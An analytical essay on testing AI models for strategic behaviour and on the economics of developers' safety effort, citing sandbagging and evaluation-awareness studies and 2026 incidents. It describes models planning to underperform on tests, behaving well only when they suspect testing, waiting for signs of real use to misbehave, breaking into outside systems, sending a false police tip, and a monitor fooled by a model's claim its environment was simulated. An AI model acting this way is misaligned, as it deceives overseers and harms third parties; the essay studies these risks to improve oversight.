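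A system can behave differently under test without having a mind. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes the diesel cars that Volkswagen programmed to recognise an emissions test and run cleanly until it was over. People planned that deception, but similar behaviour evolved unplanned in an experiment with digital organisms. The designers wanted to keep out organisms that replicated too fast, so they measured replication in particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast the rest of the time.

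In an example from the same paper, Claude 3.7 took a biology test after reading documents saying that a high score would prevent its deployment. In its reasoning, it first planned to give some wrong answers deliberately. It then reasoned that the situation was probably a test of ethical behaviour, and submitted correct answers. A tester who saw only the answers would have recorded honest conduct, but the reasoning shows that this conduct depended at least partly on the model's guess that it was being tested.

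A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort a result in either direction. The model may behave better than it would in real use, but if it believes its targets are simulated, it may also attack them more freely. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its Astra result, and nobody can correct the 29.2% without knowing which effect was larger. A model that suspected a test everywhere, even in real use, would behave the same in both places for as long as the suspicion lasted, so it would not be a problem for testers during that time. Testers should therefore worry most about how well a model can tell tests from real use.

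### If a model can hide an ability but not fake one

Developers often use test results to decide what a model may do, so a model might gain from sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below its ability. Incomplete elicitation also lowers scores, but it is a shortcoming of the testers. Bergemann and colleagues ask what a designer can still achieve when a model might sandbag. They start from the premise that an AI can fail a test it could have passed but can't pass one that is beyond it.

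In their main example, the right action in a given situation is a number θ, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The AI sees θ and the human doesn't. If the AI takes action a, the payoffs are:

H: −(a − θ)²

AI: −(a − θ − b)²

The human wants the action to fit the situation exactly, while the AI wants it to be higher by b, the AI's bias. An AI of capability c can take any action up to c. Before acting, it takes a test in which it can demonstrate any capability up to c. The designer has committed in advance to a cap for each score, which is the highest action an AI with that score may take. In practice, a cap might limit spending, the use of tools or authority to act.

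Suppose the AI buys equipment for a firm, and the right sum for a job is anywhere from nothing to $1m. An AI with a bias of 0.5 would overspend by $500,000 on every job if nothing limited its spending. A cap prevents some of this overspending, but it also blocks spending on jobs that are expensive. If the designer knew the bias, b, the best cap would be 1 − b in millions of dollars, provided the AI could spend that much. Among the jobs this cap affects, the largest overspend equals the largest shortfall.

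Bergemann and colleagues model a continuous range of capabilities, but two invented types of AI are enough to show their result. The weaker can handle purchases of up to $0.9m and the stronger up to $1m, and the designer considers them equally likely. One has no bias and the other has a bias of 0.5. A designer with full knowledge would cap the biased AI at $0.5m and let the unbiased one spend as much as it can.

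If the stronger AI is the unbiased one, the designer can offer a $1m limit to any AI that proves it can handle $1m, and a $0.5m limit to the rest. The stronger AI shows its full ability because doing so gains it more freedom. The weaker, biased AI would prefer the $1m limit but can't pass the test for it. The designer therefore does exactly as well as if they knew which AI they had.

If the stronger AI is the biased one, the designer would like to cap it at $0.5m and give the weaker AI $0.9m. But then the stronger AI could fail the harder test on purpose and collect the looser limit. To prevent this, the designer must never give a lower score a looser cap, and under that restriction the best policy is to ignore the scores and set one cap for both. It equals 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, or about $0.65m. The table gives the human's average loss, measured as the squared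 error with $1m counted as 1:

| | Full knowledge | Caps that depend on the test | One cap for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger AI is unbiased | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.054 |
| Stronger AI is biased | 0.042 | 0.054 | 0.054 |

The test is worth as much as full knowledge in the first row and nothing in the second. The paper proves the same results for a continuous range of types when bias falls or rises steadily with capability. If bias is highest at middling capability, the best schedule puts the middle range under a common cap and relaxes the cap for AIs that prove they are very capable. These results cover only upper limits on action. According to the paper, such limits are not always the best possible permissions, but they came close in simulations.

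Bergemann and colleagues quote the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which require stronger protections as a model's measured capability rises. This makes sense if the model doesn't adjust its score to influence how it is treated. But if a model acts as if it valued wide permissions, these policies give it a reason to score low, because a low score leads to weaker protections.

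The designer in this example also knows a great deal about the AI's bias. She doesn't observe it, but she knows how it varies with capability, which is close to what propensity tests are supposed to find out. If she wrongly believes that the stronger AI is the unbiased one, she gives $1m to the AI that overspends and $0.5m to the one she could have trusted. Her average loss is then 0.104, nearly twice what it would be if she ignored the test.

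The evidence on Astra doesn't settle which row applies. In AISI's simulation, unrequested attacks became more common from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which looks like bias that grows with capability. But a model that lacked the skill to complete such an attack would score zero whatever its dispositions. OpenAI's scope test suggests the opposite, though it has the weaknesses already described. A cautious designer would probably lean towards the single cap until the evidence improves, and accept that it restricts some models more than they deserve.

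Bergemann and colleagues offer two readings of the AI's preferences in these formulas. On the literal reading, preferences are whatever training has reinforced. On the looser one, they are only a compact description of consistent choices, which is how economists often treat consumers' preferences. The AI doesn't need a conscious plan for their model to apply, but its behaviour must be stable enough to look as if it were maximising something, which may depend on the instructions it receives. If a developer retrains or discards the AI models it catches misbehaving and keeps the rest, the remaining models will tend to be ones whose misbehaviour the tests miss.

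The strongest assumption about preferences is that a model's behaviour during the test depends on what it expects to happen afterwards. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions, but those experiments gave the models this information directly. It is much less certain that a model would infer the consequences unprompted and care about them as consistently as the formula requires. The paper also leaves evaluation awareness to future work, so its AI always knows when it is being tested.

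### A test that affects what it measures

Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, works out how much a model would underperform in such a case. An AI has true ability η and chooses a test performance a, which can't exceed η. Underperforming costs it ½(η − a)². With probability ω the designer sees the score and uses it, and each extra point of performance then lowers the chance of deployment by ν. The AI values deployment at B and discounts the future by a factor δ. Its best performance is:

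a = η − δBων, or zero if that is negative

The shortfall grows with the value of deployment and with how strongly the designer reacts to the score. If η is 0.8 and δBν is 0.3, the AI performs at 0.8 when the designer never uses the score, at 0.7 when she uses it one time in three, and at 0.5 when she always uses it. The test becomes less reliable because she acts on the score, even though the measuring instrument is equally accurate in all three cases.

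The damage is limited because every AI in the formula underperforms by the same amount until its score reaches zero, so a designer who knew that amount could add it back. To know it, however, she would need to know how much each model valued deployment, which is another hidden value. Tian also assumes that high scores always count against the AI. If high scores brought wider access, as they do for the stronger and unbiased purchasing AI, the AI would have no reason to underperform.

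A developer could run some tests whose results don't affect whether it releases the model. But it would have to ignore even bad results when making that decision, and a model that had learned about past releases might not expect it to.

### Designing tests for a strategic subject

Kovařík and colleagues reply that testers can plan for a model that understands its situation and acts strategically. They want tests that stay informative even then, and they use game theory to check whether a given test does. In their worked example, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant, releases it only if the tests never catch it writing deliberately insecure code, and then uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it prefers to write insecure code once in use.

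The simplest argument for safety assumes that a misaligned assistant misbehaves at the same rate in tests as in use. If such an assistant wrote insecure code 1% of the time, a clean record over 1,000 tests would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. A strategic assistant that recognised every test would pass them all and could then misbehave in all 10,000 later uses, so the clean record would not be evidence against this kind of misalignment.

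Now suppose the company makes tests and real use impossible to tell apart. The assistant has to misbehave at a single rate p in both, and it does best by maximising its chance of passing times the number of harmful acts afterwards:

(1 − p)^1,000 × 10,000p

The misaligned assistant does best by writing insecure code about 1 time in 1,000. At that rate the company catches it 63% of the time. If it gets through, it writes insecure code about 10 times instead of 10,000. A clean test record lowers the chance of misalignment only from 50% to about 27%, so the company still knows little about the assistant's values. Most of the benefit of testing comes from the restraint the assistant must show to pass.

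This benefit depends heavily on the tests being indistinguishable from use. Kovařík and colleagues consider an assistant that sometimes sees an unmistakable sign of real use, which no test contains. It can wait for the sign and behave perfectly until then. With the payoffs above, waiting becomes the better strategy once more than about 1 use in 1,000 carries the sign. If 1 in 100 does, the assistant writes insecure code 100 times and the company never catches it in testing. Running more tests makes the problem worse in one respect, because it lowers the share of recognisable uses above which waiting is better.

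That is a demanding standard for any company that gives its model internet access and real customers. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that testers may overlook harmful acts or mistake them for honest errors, and they warn against concluding from their toy model that enough tests can make the harm as small as one likes. They also discuss the opposite worry, that testing will eventually fail against much more capable systems and that work on better tests creates a false sense of safety, but they think the evidence for this is far from conclusive.

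The results from 2026 support the case for realistic tests more strongly than they support confidence that testers can make them realistic. OpenAI simulated its own coding work, starting from tasks that staff had given to models, and found faults that tests with a planted temptation no longer revealed. AISI concluded that information from earlier incidents helps testers assess a model's behaviour, and believes it can scale the method up considerably. But a test based on an earlier incident is designed to find a known kind of failure, and AISI calls the detection of new kinds an "urgent and open technical question".

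Testers could also examine a model's internals instead of relying on its behavior. OpenAI's *Safety overview* acknowledges that auditing alignment requires more than reading a model's written reasoning. Kovařík and colleagues think such methods may be harder to deceive than ordinary benchmarks, but that a sufficiently capable model might learn to defeat them too. A developer can also restrict the model's inputs so that real use looks more like the tests, or hide new tests among real tasks after release. Restrictions make the product less useful, and hidden tests work only if the developer keeps writing and running them.

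## Developers' effort, and why it falls short

After releasing a model, a developer still has to write new tests, keep the safeguards current, watch how customers use the model, ban those who abuse it and patch faults as they come to light. It also has to test every update and protect the weights from theft. If a fault is serious enough, the developer has to withdraw the model or return to an earlier version, which it can do quickly only if it has kept that version ready.

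A customer can't tell when the developer last updated its filters or how many people read the abuse reports. The work is also expensive. OpenAI says its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run whatever the company monitors (Heath, 2026, *Will Anthropic slow down?*), and it pays for that extra computing even when nothing goes wrong.

### Two products that changed after release

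OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and kept revising it. An update that the company finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. No test in May 2024 could have found this fault, because the update that caused it did not exist yet.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, so the model learned to give answers people liked. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

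A sycophancy test might well have caught the problem in the updated model, but OpenAI's launch process didn't include one, even though its researchers were already studying related issues such as emotional reliance on chatbots. The update did well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

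Its care after the launch was better. Staff watched early use over the weekend and decided by Sunday that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, and on Monday they began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A change to the software around the model, rather than a new model, caused the trouble with xAI's chatbot Grok in July 2025. According to xAI's statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, the company made the change on 7 July and accidentally brought back old instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and others told it to follow the tone of the post it was answering and to keep the reply engaging. Grok went on to echo extremist users, praise Hitler and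 call itself "MechaHitler".

A few lines of text can have this effect because a new system prompt can change an AI's behaviour quickly without a full update, as Lucas Hansen of the non-profit CivAI explained to Fortune (2025). xAI's staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and ran experiments to find the instructions responsible. The old instructions had been live for 16 hours when the company switched Grok off on X, the social network where it answers users. xAI then removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

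Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and outsiders can't check how either firm approved its change. But the dates alone show that a model's test results are a poor guide to a product that its developer keeps altering. They also show that it helps when developers run a model on their own servers, since both firms could undo the damage within days.

### Why a developer spends too little

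Both episodes may simply have been mistakes of the kind any firm sometimes makes. But economic theory gives a reason to expect that even a firm that made no mistakes would take too little care.

Let e be the developer's effort over a year, c(e) the cost of that effort, p(e) the chance of serious harm in the year and H the size of the harm. The model's type is already fixed. Society does best at the level of effort that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

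c(e) + p(e)H

A developer that counts only its own money expects to pay for a fraction s of the harm, its liability share. It minimises:

c(e) + s·p(e)H

The developer pays for all of its effort but gets only a fraction s of the benefit, so it puts in too little whenever s is below 1.

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose effort is measured in millions of dollars, so that c(e) = e, the harm is $1bn, and p(e) is 4%/(1 + e). The yearly risk is 4% with no effort; the first $1m halves it, and each further million reduces it by less. In millions of dollars, the total cost to society is e + 40/(1 + e), which is lowest when (1 + e)² = 40. The best level of effort for society is therefore about $5.3m, which lowers the risk to 0.63%. A developer with a liability share of 10% instead minimises e + 4/(1 + e), so it spends $1m and leaves the risk at 2%.

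A second million would lower the expected harm from $20m to $13.3m. Society would gain $6.7m from it, but the developer would save only $0.67m, which is less than the million it would have to spend. The table shows what the developer does at other liability shares:

| Liability share | Developer's effort | Yearly risk | Effort plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5.3m | 0.63% | $11.6m |
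| 50% | $3.5m | 0.89% | $12.4m |
| 25% | $2.2m | 1.26% | $14.8m |
| 10% | $1.0m | 2.00% | $21.0m |
| 2.5% or less | nothing | 4.00% | $40.0m |

Most of the loss to society comes at the bottom of the table, where the developer's share of liability is smallest. A developer that pays for half the harm does nearly as well as one that pays for all of it, but one that pays for a fortieth does nothing. In this example, then, rules that raise the liability share do the most good where the share is very small.

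Malenfant uses the economist Bengt Holmström's model of effort in teams to build a similar gap into the game in which language models can pay to uncover a hazard that threatens another. GPT-5.6 Sol always paid when its share of the team's gain was just large enough to cover its cost, and never paid when the share was just too small. Anthropic's Fable 5, however, paid in 98% of the cases where it stood to lose by doing so. The formula for developers would miss such behaviour in firms, because it assumes that a firm cares only about its own costs. Some people who run AI companies presumably care about more than that.

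### Losses, customers, staff and rivals

Even a purely selfish firm has reasons besides liability to take care. An incident can damage its own systems, drive away customers or distract its engineers for months. If these private losses total L, the developer minimises c(e) + p(e)(sH + L). In the example, an L of $100m has the same effect as doubling the liability share to 20%. Effort rises from $1m to $1.8m, and the risk falls to 1.4%.

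The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face harmed OpenAI as well as its victim. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a pause in training, covered in Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company moved staff to security and safety work, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

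Customers are a less dependable source of pressure. A bank that buys an AI agent will want it to be secure, but the people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o liked it, and their approval helped persuade OpenAI to release it. After xAI repaired Grok, some users on X asked for "MechaHitler" back. Customers reward care when they can see it and would suffer without it, which is often not the case when the victim is a stranger. Concern for reputation has a similar weakness, because a developer's reputation suffers only after people learn of an incident and who caused it, which can take a long time.

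Staff can press for care by threatening to leave, but they lose that influence once they have gone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two former leaders of safety or alignment teams recently left the company.

Competition reduces effort when care takes time. Suppose every $1m of effort also delays the product enough to lose the developer another $1m in sales to a rival. With a liability share of 10% and no other losses, the developer in the example now spends only $0.4m, and the risk rises to 2.8%. If it would also lose $100m of its own in an incident, the two effects cancel out, so it spends $1m again and the risk returns to 2%. Much of the lost revenue is not a loss to society, since customers get a similar product from the rival, though the rival may be less careful.

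"Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (Semafor, February 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pledge that applies only when a developer is well ahead offers the least protection in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is probably greatest.

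Yet in early April, about two months later, Anthropic began to move large numbers of staff into security, Gizmodo reports. Around 150 product engineers went to the security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Product teams stopped developing new features, and researchers who normally trained new models worked on safeguards and security instead. Anthropic began the move months before it disclosed any break-ins by its models, so public embarrassment over them can't have prompted it.

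One plausible explanation is that developers' interests are closer to society's on security than on any other kind of care. A thief who copies the weights takes the company's most valuable property, so the company itself bears a large loss (L). It stands to lose much less when a customer uses its model to defraud a stranger. If this is right, the staff moves are good evidence that developers will protect themselves, but only weak evidence that they will take enough care to protect others.

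The pauses of August 2026 are also hard to interpret. Both companies gave up time in a race, which counts against the view that competition eliminates effort. But the pauses followed serious incidents, and OpenAI's lasted two weeks. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called its pause a positive sign and argued that what matters is whether laboratories give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios wrote that there was no assurance they would, partly because of market pressure. That pressure could grow when the companies sell shares to the public. Heath, writing before Anthropic's planned share sale, found it hard to imagine that investors in a listed company would calmly accept a pause like OpenAI's.

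Anthropic's request is consistent with this. When it disclosed its pauses, it said that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". In the example, the extra $1m of lost sales disappears if the rival slows down by the same amount, so each firm may be willing to take care that neither would take alone. A sceptic could answer that a leading company also gains from a slowdown that holds its rivals in place. The problem is still real if so, but that gain is a reason to look closely at who sets the pace.

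### When two firms share the work

Safety often depends on other firms' care as well as the developer's. A hospital's chatbot, for instance, might use one company's general model that another company has adapted. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how placing a weak safety duty on the adapting firm can make the product less safe. Regulators may be tempted to place the duty there because that firm knows how people will use the product.

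In the simplest version of the model, a general developer brings a product to safety level x at a cost of x², and a specialist then raises it to y at a cost of (y − x)². Customers pay more for a safer product, and the model sets revenue equal to y. If the firms split revenue equally and there is no regulation, the developer maximizes its profit by raising safety to 0.25. The specialist adds another 0.25, bringing the product to 0.50, and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875.

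Now a regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of at least 0.49. This lowers the product's safety from 0.50 to 0.49, because the developer can now do nothing and leave the specialist to bring the product all the way up to the minimum. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, half the revenue at no cost. The specialist's profit falls to about 0.005, which is still better than abandoning the product.

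The drop can be larger. With an equal split, a minimum anywhere between 0.375 and 0.50 makes it profitable for the developer to stop contributing, and safety then falls to the minimum. Near the bottom of that range, the product loses a quarter of its safety. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.50 improves safety, although the specialist bears most of the cost. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every fixed revenue split that gives each firm something, some weak minimum on the specialist lowers safety. When they let the firms renegotiate the split after the rule appears, the minimum of 0.49 still lowers safety. The developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and leaves the specialist with no profit.

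Minimums for both firms work much better. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. The firms could have agreed on this without a regulator, but once the developer had done its part, the specialist would have earned more by doing less than it promised. The rule makes the specialist's promise credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

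The result depends on some generous assumptions. The regulator in the model can measure safety and punish any shortfall, so the effort isn't really hidden. Customers also pay for safety directly, and outsiders suffer no harm. Relaxing these assumptions would change the numbers, but the developer would still be tempted to do less. A company that knows somebody downstream must meet a standard has less reason to help meet it, and if outsiders can't see how much it contributes, it can withdraw its help unnoticed.

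### Harm before release

The incidents of 2026 show that care is already necessary while developers are testing a model, even though release is a convenient point at which to separate testing from care.

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. To measure the model's hacking ability, OpenAI ran it without the protections it gives to customers' models. OpenAI later tested the model with such protections, using ChatGPT's system prompt and software, and its tendency to break into surrounding infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, covered most of the company's internal coding work but not these evaluations.

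OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably optimistic, since the company had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. But staff had noticed warning signs even without these monitors. In late May, one internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber evaluations, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

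The model's own tendencies also contributed, and OpenAI had helped to shape them. Some training runs rewarded agents for getting round broken tools or copying hidden answers, which would have taught them to do so again. A tendency to cheat that an evaluation finds may therefore be the result of careless training.

The formula for effort doesn't fully explain this failure. OpenAI's own systems were at risk, so it had a strong private reason to be careful, and it already owned the monitors. It seems to have underestimated the danger, and the people who saw the early signs did not get them to the people who could have acted. A higher liability share helps with such failures only indirectly, by giving the firm more reason to look for dangers and organise itself better. OpenAI has since required monitoring for all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. For the most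 severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for testing, and a configuration error in a third party's test environment gave them internet access. Anthropic relied on that firm to be careful, much as the public relies on Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic now has a system that blocks anything resembling an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also cut off most outbound internet traffic.

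Safer testing can mean less testing, at least for a while. OODA Loop reports that Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. During such a pause, the company learns less about what its new models can do. Any rule that makes developers pay for accidents during testing needs to account for this, because a developer could avoid accidents by skipping the riskiest tests, which are often the most informative.

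### Thin testing

Outsiders cannot see how hard a developer looks for faults. For example, the public learned that OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy only because the company said so afterwards.

A developer may skip a test that would benefit society because a bad result would block a profitable release. The invented model from earlier has a one in five chance of being dangerous and, if it is, causes $200m of expected harm a year under low effort. An extra test costs $2m and has an even chance of detecting the danger if it exists, so it blocks the release one time in ten and prevents $20m of harm on average. If a blocked release costs the developer $30m in profit, the test also costs it $3m in profit on average. Society gains $15m from the test even if all of the lost profit counts as a social loss. A developer with a liability share of 10% saves $2m in expected damages but gives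 up $5m in testing costs and expected profit, so it skips the test.

The developer would run the test willingly only if its share were above 25%. A rule that requires "testing" might not change much, since the developer could satisfy it with a cheap test that rarely finds anything. Someone has to specify the test, watch the developer run it, or run it independently.

### Open weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can do little more to reduce the risk. Marketing AI Institute quotes a commentator, Roetzer, who said OpenAI could not have rolled back its GPT-4o update if the model had been open. A developer can still warn people about the old version and publish a corrected one, but nobody has to install it, and people who want to misuse the model have good reason not to.

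Suppose, in the earlier example, that the developer's effort after release affects only a tenth of the risk, because the rest comes from copies outside its control. The yearly risk is then 3.6% + 0.4%/(1 + e). With a liability share of 10%, the developer would spend nothing and the risk would stay at 4%. Even if it paid for all of the harm, it would spend just $1m, and the risk would fall only to 3.8%. For a model on the developer's own servers, the same increase in liability share cuts the risk from 2% to 0.63%.

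Liability could still influence the decision to publish. A risk of 4% a year means $40m of expected harm, and a developer that had to pay for much of it might filter the training data more carefully, test for longer or keep the weights to itself. It would have to do these things before release, because afterwards it can do little to reduce the risk.

Published weights protect users from careless changes by the developer. People who run their own copy keep the version they chose, so the developer can't suddenly make it sycophantic or put old instructions into its prompt. Deployers who adapt and host open models can also add safeguards. The hidden action that matters most is then the care these deployers take, and there may be thousands of them.

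## Monitoring: making effort and harm visible

A regulator can reward care or punish carelessness only if somebody can observe something that depends on care. Three things are worth watching: the model's behaviour, the harm that other people suffer from it, and the developer's effort to prevent that harm. A model can misbehave without hurting anyone, and a careful developer can still have an accident, so evidence about one of the three is an imperfect guide to the others. Different people also see different parts:

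| Who looks | Model's behaviour | Harm | Developer's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Logs of whatever runs on its own servers | Complaints, and what its own searches find | Nearly everything |
| Deployer | Logs of its own product | Its customers' losses | Very little |
| Auditor | Samples of logs, at intervals | The firm's incident records | Whether staff followed the written procedures |
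| Embedded evaluator (an outsider working inside the firm) | Logs and tests as they happen | Incidents under investigation | Daily practice, as far as the access agreement allows |
| Government | What firms report or let it test | Reports from firms and victims | Mostly documents |
| Whistleblower | Whatever the job gives access to | Incidents known inside the firm | Ignored warnings and skipped tests |

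### Searching the logs

Developers hold the fullest record of what their models do, but much of it goes unread. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models, which it had found by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations. Anthropic (2026) later explained that the scan had missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling records for METR's planned independent investigation of the incidents. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unnoticed in Anthropic's files for about seven months.

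Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The fourth incident was discovered because an outsider was about to see the records, which is some evidence that outside scrutiny makes a company search more carefully.

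Automated monitors can catch such behaviour as it happens, but some types work better than others. Anthropic tested several on incidents it already knew about. Its new live monitors, which block actions, caught the behaviour reliably. Another monitor, which checks a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the most worrying case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, so the monitor treated the harm as unreal. A monitor that relies on the model's own account can miss harm when that account is wrong, and records kept by the systems the model touches are a useful check.

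Deployers have a harder job because they see only part of the system. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises a workshop that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Participants warned that ordinary network monitoring may not pick up prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains hidden instructions. An AI system also may not respond the same way twice, so investigators cannot count on reproducing an incident and need records made when it happened. Participants wanted contracts to cover in more detail who must notify whom. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to examine how logging should change.

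### How victims find out

Two cases from the summer of 2026 show how slowly harm can come to light. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

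| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 19 June | 18 July |
| Developer knows of it | By 12 August (54 days later) | 28 September (72 days later) |
| Developer tells the organisation affected | 10 September (29 days later) | 7 October (9 days later) |
| Total delay | 83 days | 81 days |

In both cases, most of the delay came before the developer knew anything. A duty to report at once would have saved about four weeks in Australia and nine days in Philadelphia, but only better monitoring could have shortened the rest of the delay.

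The Medicare case had a third source of delay. OpenAI sent its notice at 2.42 a.m. to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. A named contact on each side would probably have helped more than a stricter deadline.

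Neither incident seems to have done much direct damage. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and the police website's records show that the tip went to spam. But neither organisation had noticed anything on its own, and similar delays after a more harmful intrusion would leave the victim exposed for months. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he supported mandatory reporting of breaches and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

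Early reports will sometimes be wrong. In July, Anthropic first described the break-ins by its models as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed their targets were simulated. After a longer investigation, the company concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that they had disregarded considerable evidence that the targets were real. Victims still need early reports, because they can fix a vulnerability without knowing why a model exploited it.

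On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed the Philadelphia tip and several other incidents, many of them on government websites. Its models had also submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. The same day, the Trump administration said it now required AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. A Federal Trade Commission spokesman called this "not optional", according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). But the Axios report on the requirement mentioned no way of checking compliance and no sanctions, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

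Public databases depend on such disclosures. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, dates from September and covers break-ins between April and July. Nobody knows how many incidents are missing. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, but puts the likely number at more than 80. His company sells security services, and the two figures may not cover the same things.

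### Why a weak signal of effort is still worth having

When harm is rare, it is a poor measure of care, so an incentive scheme needs better evidence. In the first invented example, a safe model caused harm in 1% of years with low effort and 0.1% with high effort. If an observer initially thinks low and high effort are equally likely, a year without harm should lower their estimate of the chance of low effort only from 50% to 49.8%.

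Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out which additional evidence is worth using. An agent chooses effort a, which nobody else sees. Everyone sees an outcome x and possibly a further signal y, such as a supervisor's report. The probability of seeing a particular x and y, given effort a, is f(x, y; a). The signal adds nothing if this probability splits into two parts:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

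Effort appears only in h, which does not contain y, so the signal adds no information about effort once people know the outcome. In every other case, the signal is informative, and Holmstrom proves that some contract using it makes both sides better off than the best contract based on the outcome alone. This holds however noisy the signal is, provided that it costs nothing to collect and use. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, a later paper that re-examines the assumptions, describes the principle as widely believed to be the most robust result in the study of moral hazard.

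Holmstrom's example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. The machine can also fail because of a component he doesn't control. If the owner can see which component broke, she can pay him more when the failure wasn't his fault, so his pay reflects his work more fairly. An investigation after an AI incident can similarly help establish who was at fault. If it finds that a contractor misconfigured a test environment, the developer deserves less blame for the misconfiguration, though perhaps some for failing to check it.

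A regulator could use planted alerts to gauge a developer's effort long before any harm occurs. Suppose an auditor puts a harmless fake alert into a developer's monitoring system and records whether staff respond within 30 minutes. As an invented example, say a careful developer responds in time 90% of the time and a careless one 30%. If the two are equally likely at first, a single missed alert raises the chance that the developer is careless from 50% to 87.5%. The auditor learns far more from that missed alert than from a year without harm, and can repeat the test every month.

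The length of a developer's safety policy does not help distinguish careful firms from careless ones if both write equally long policies.

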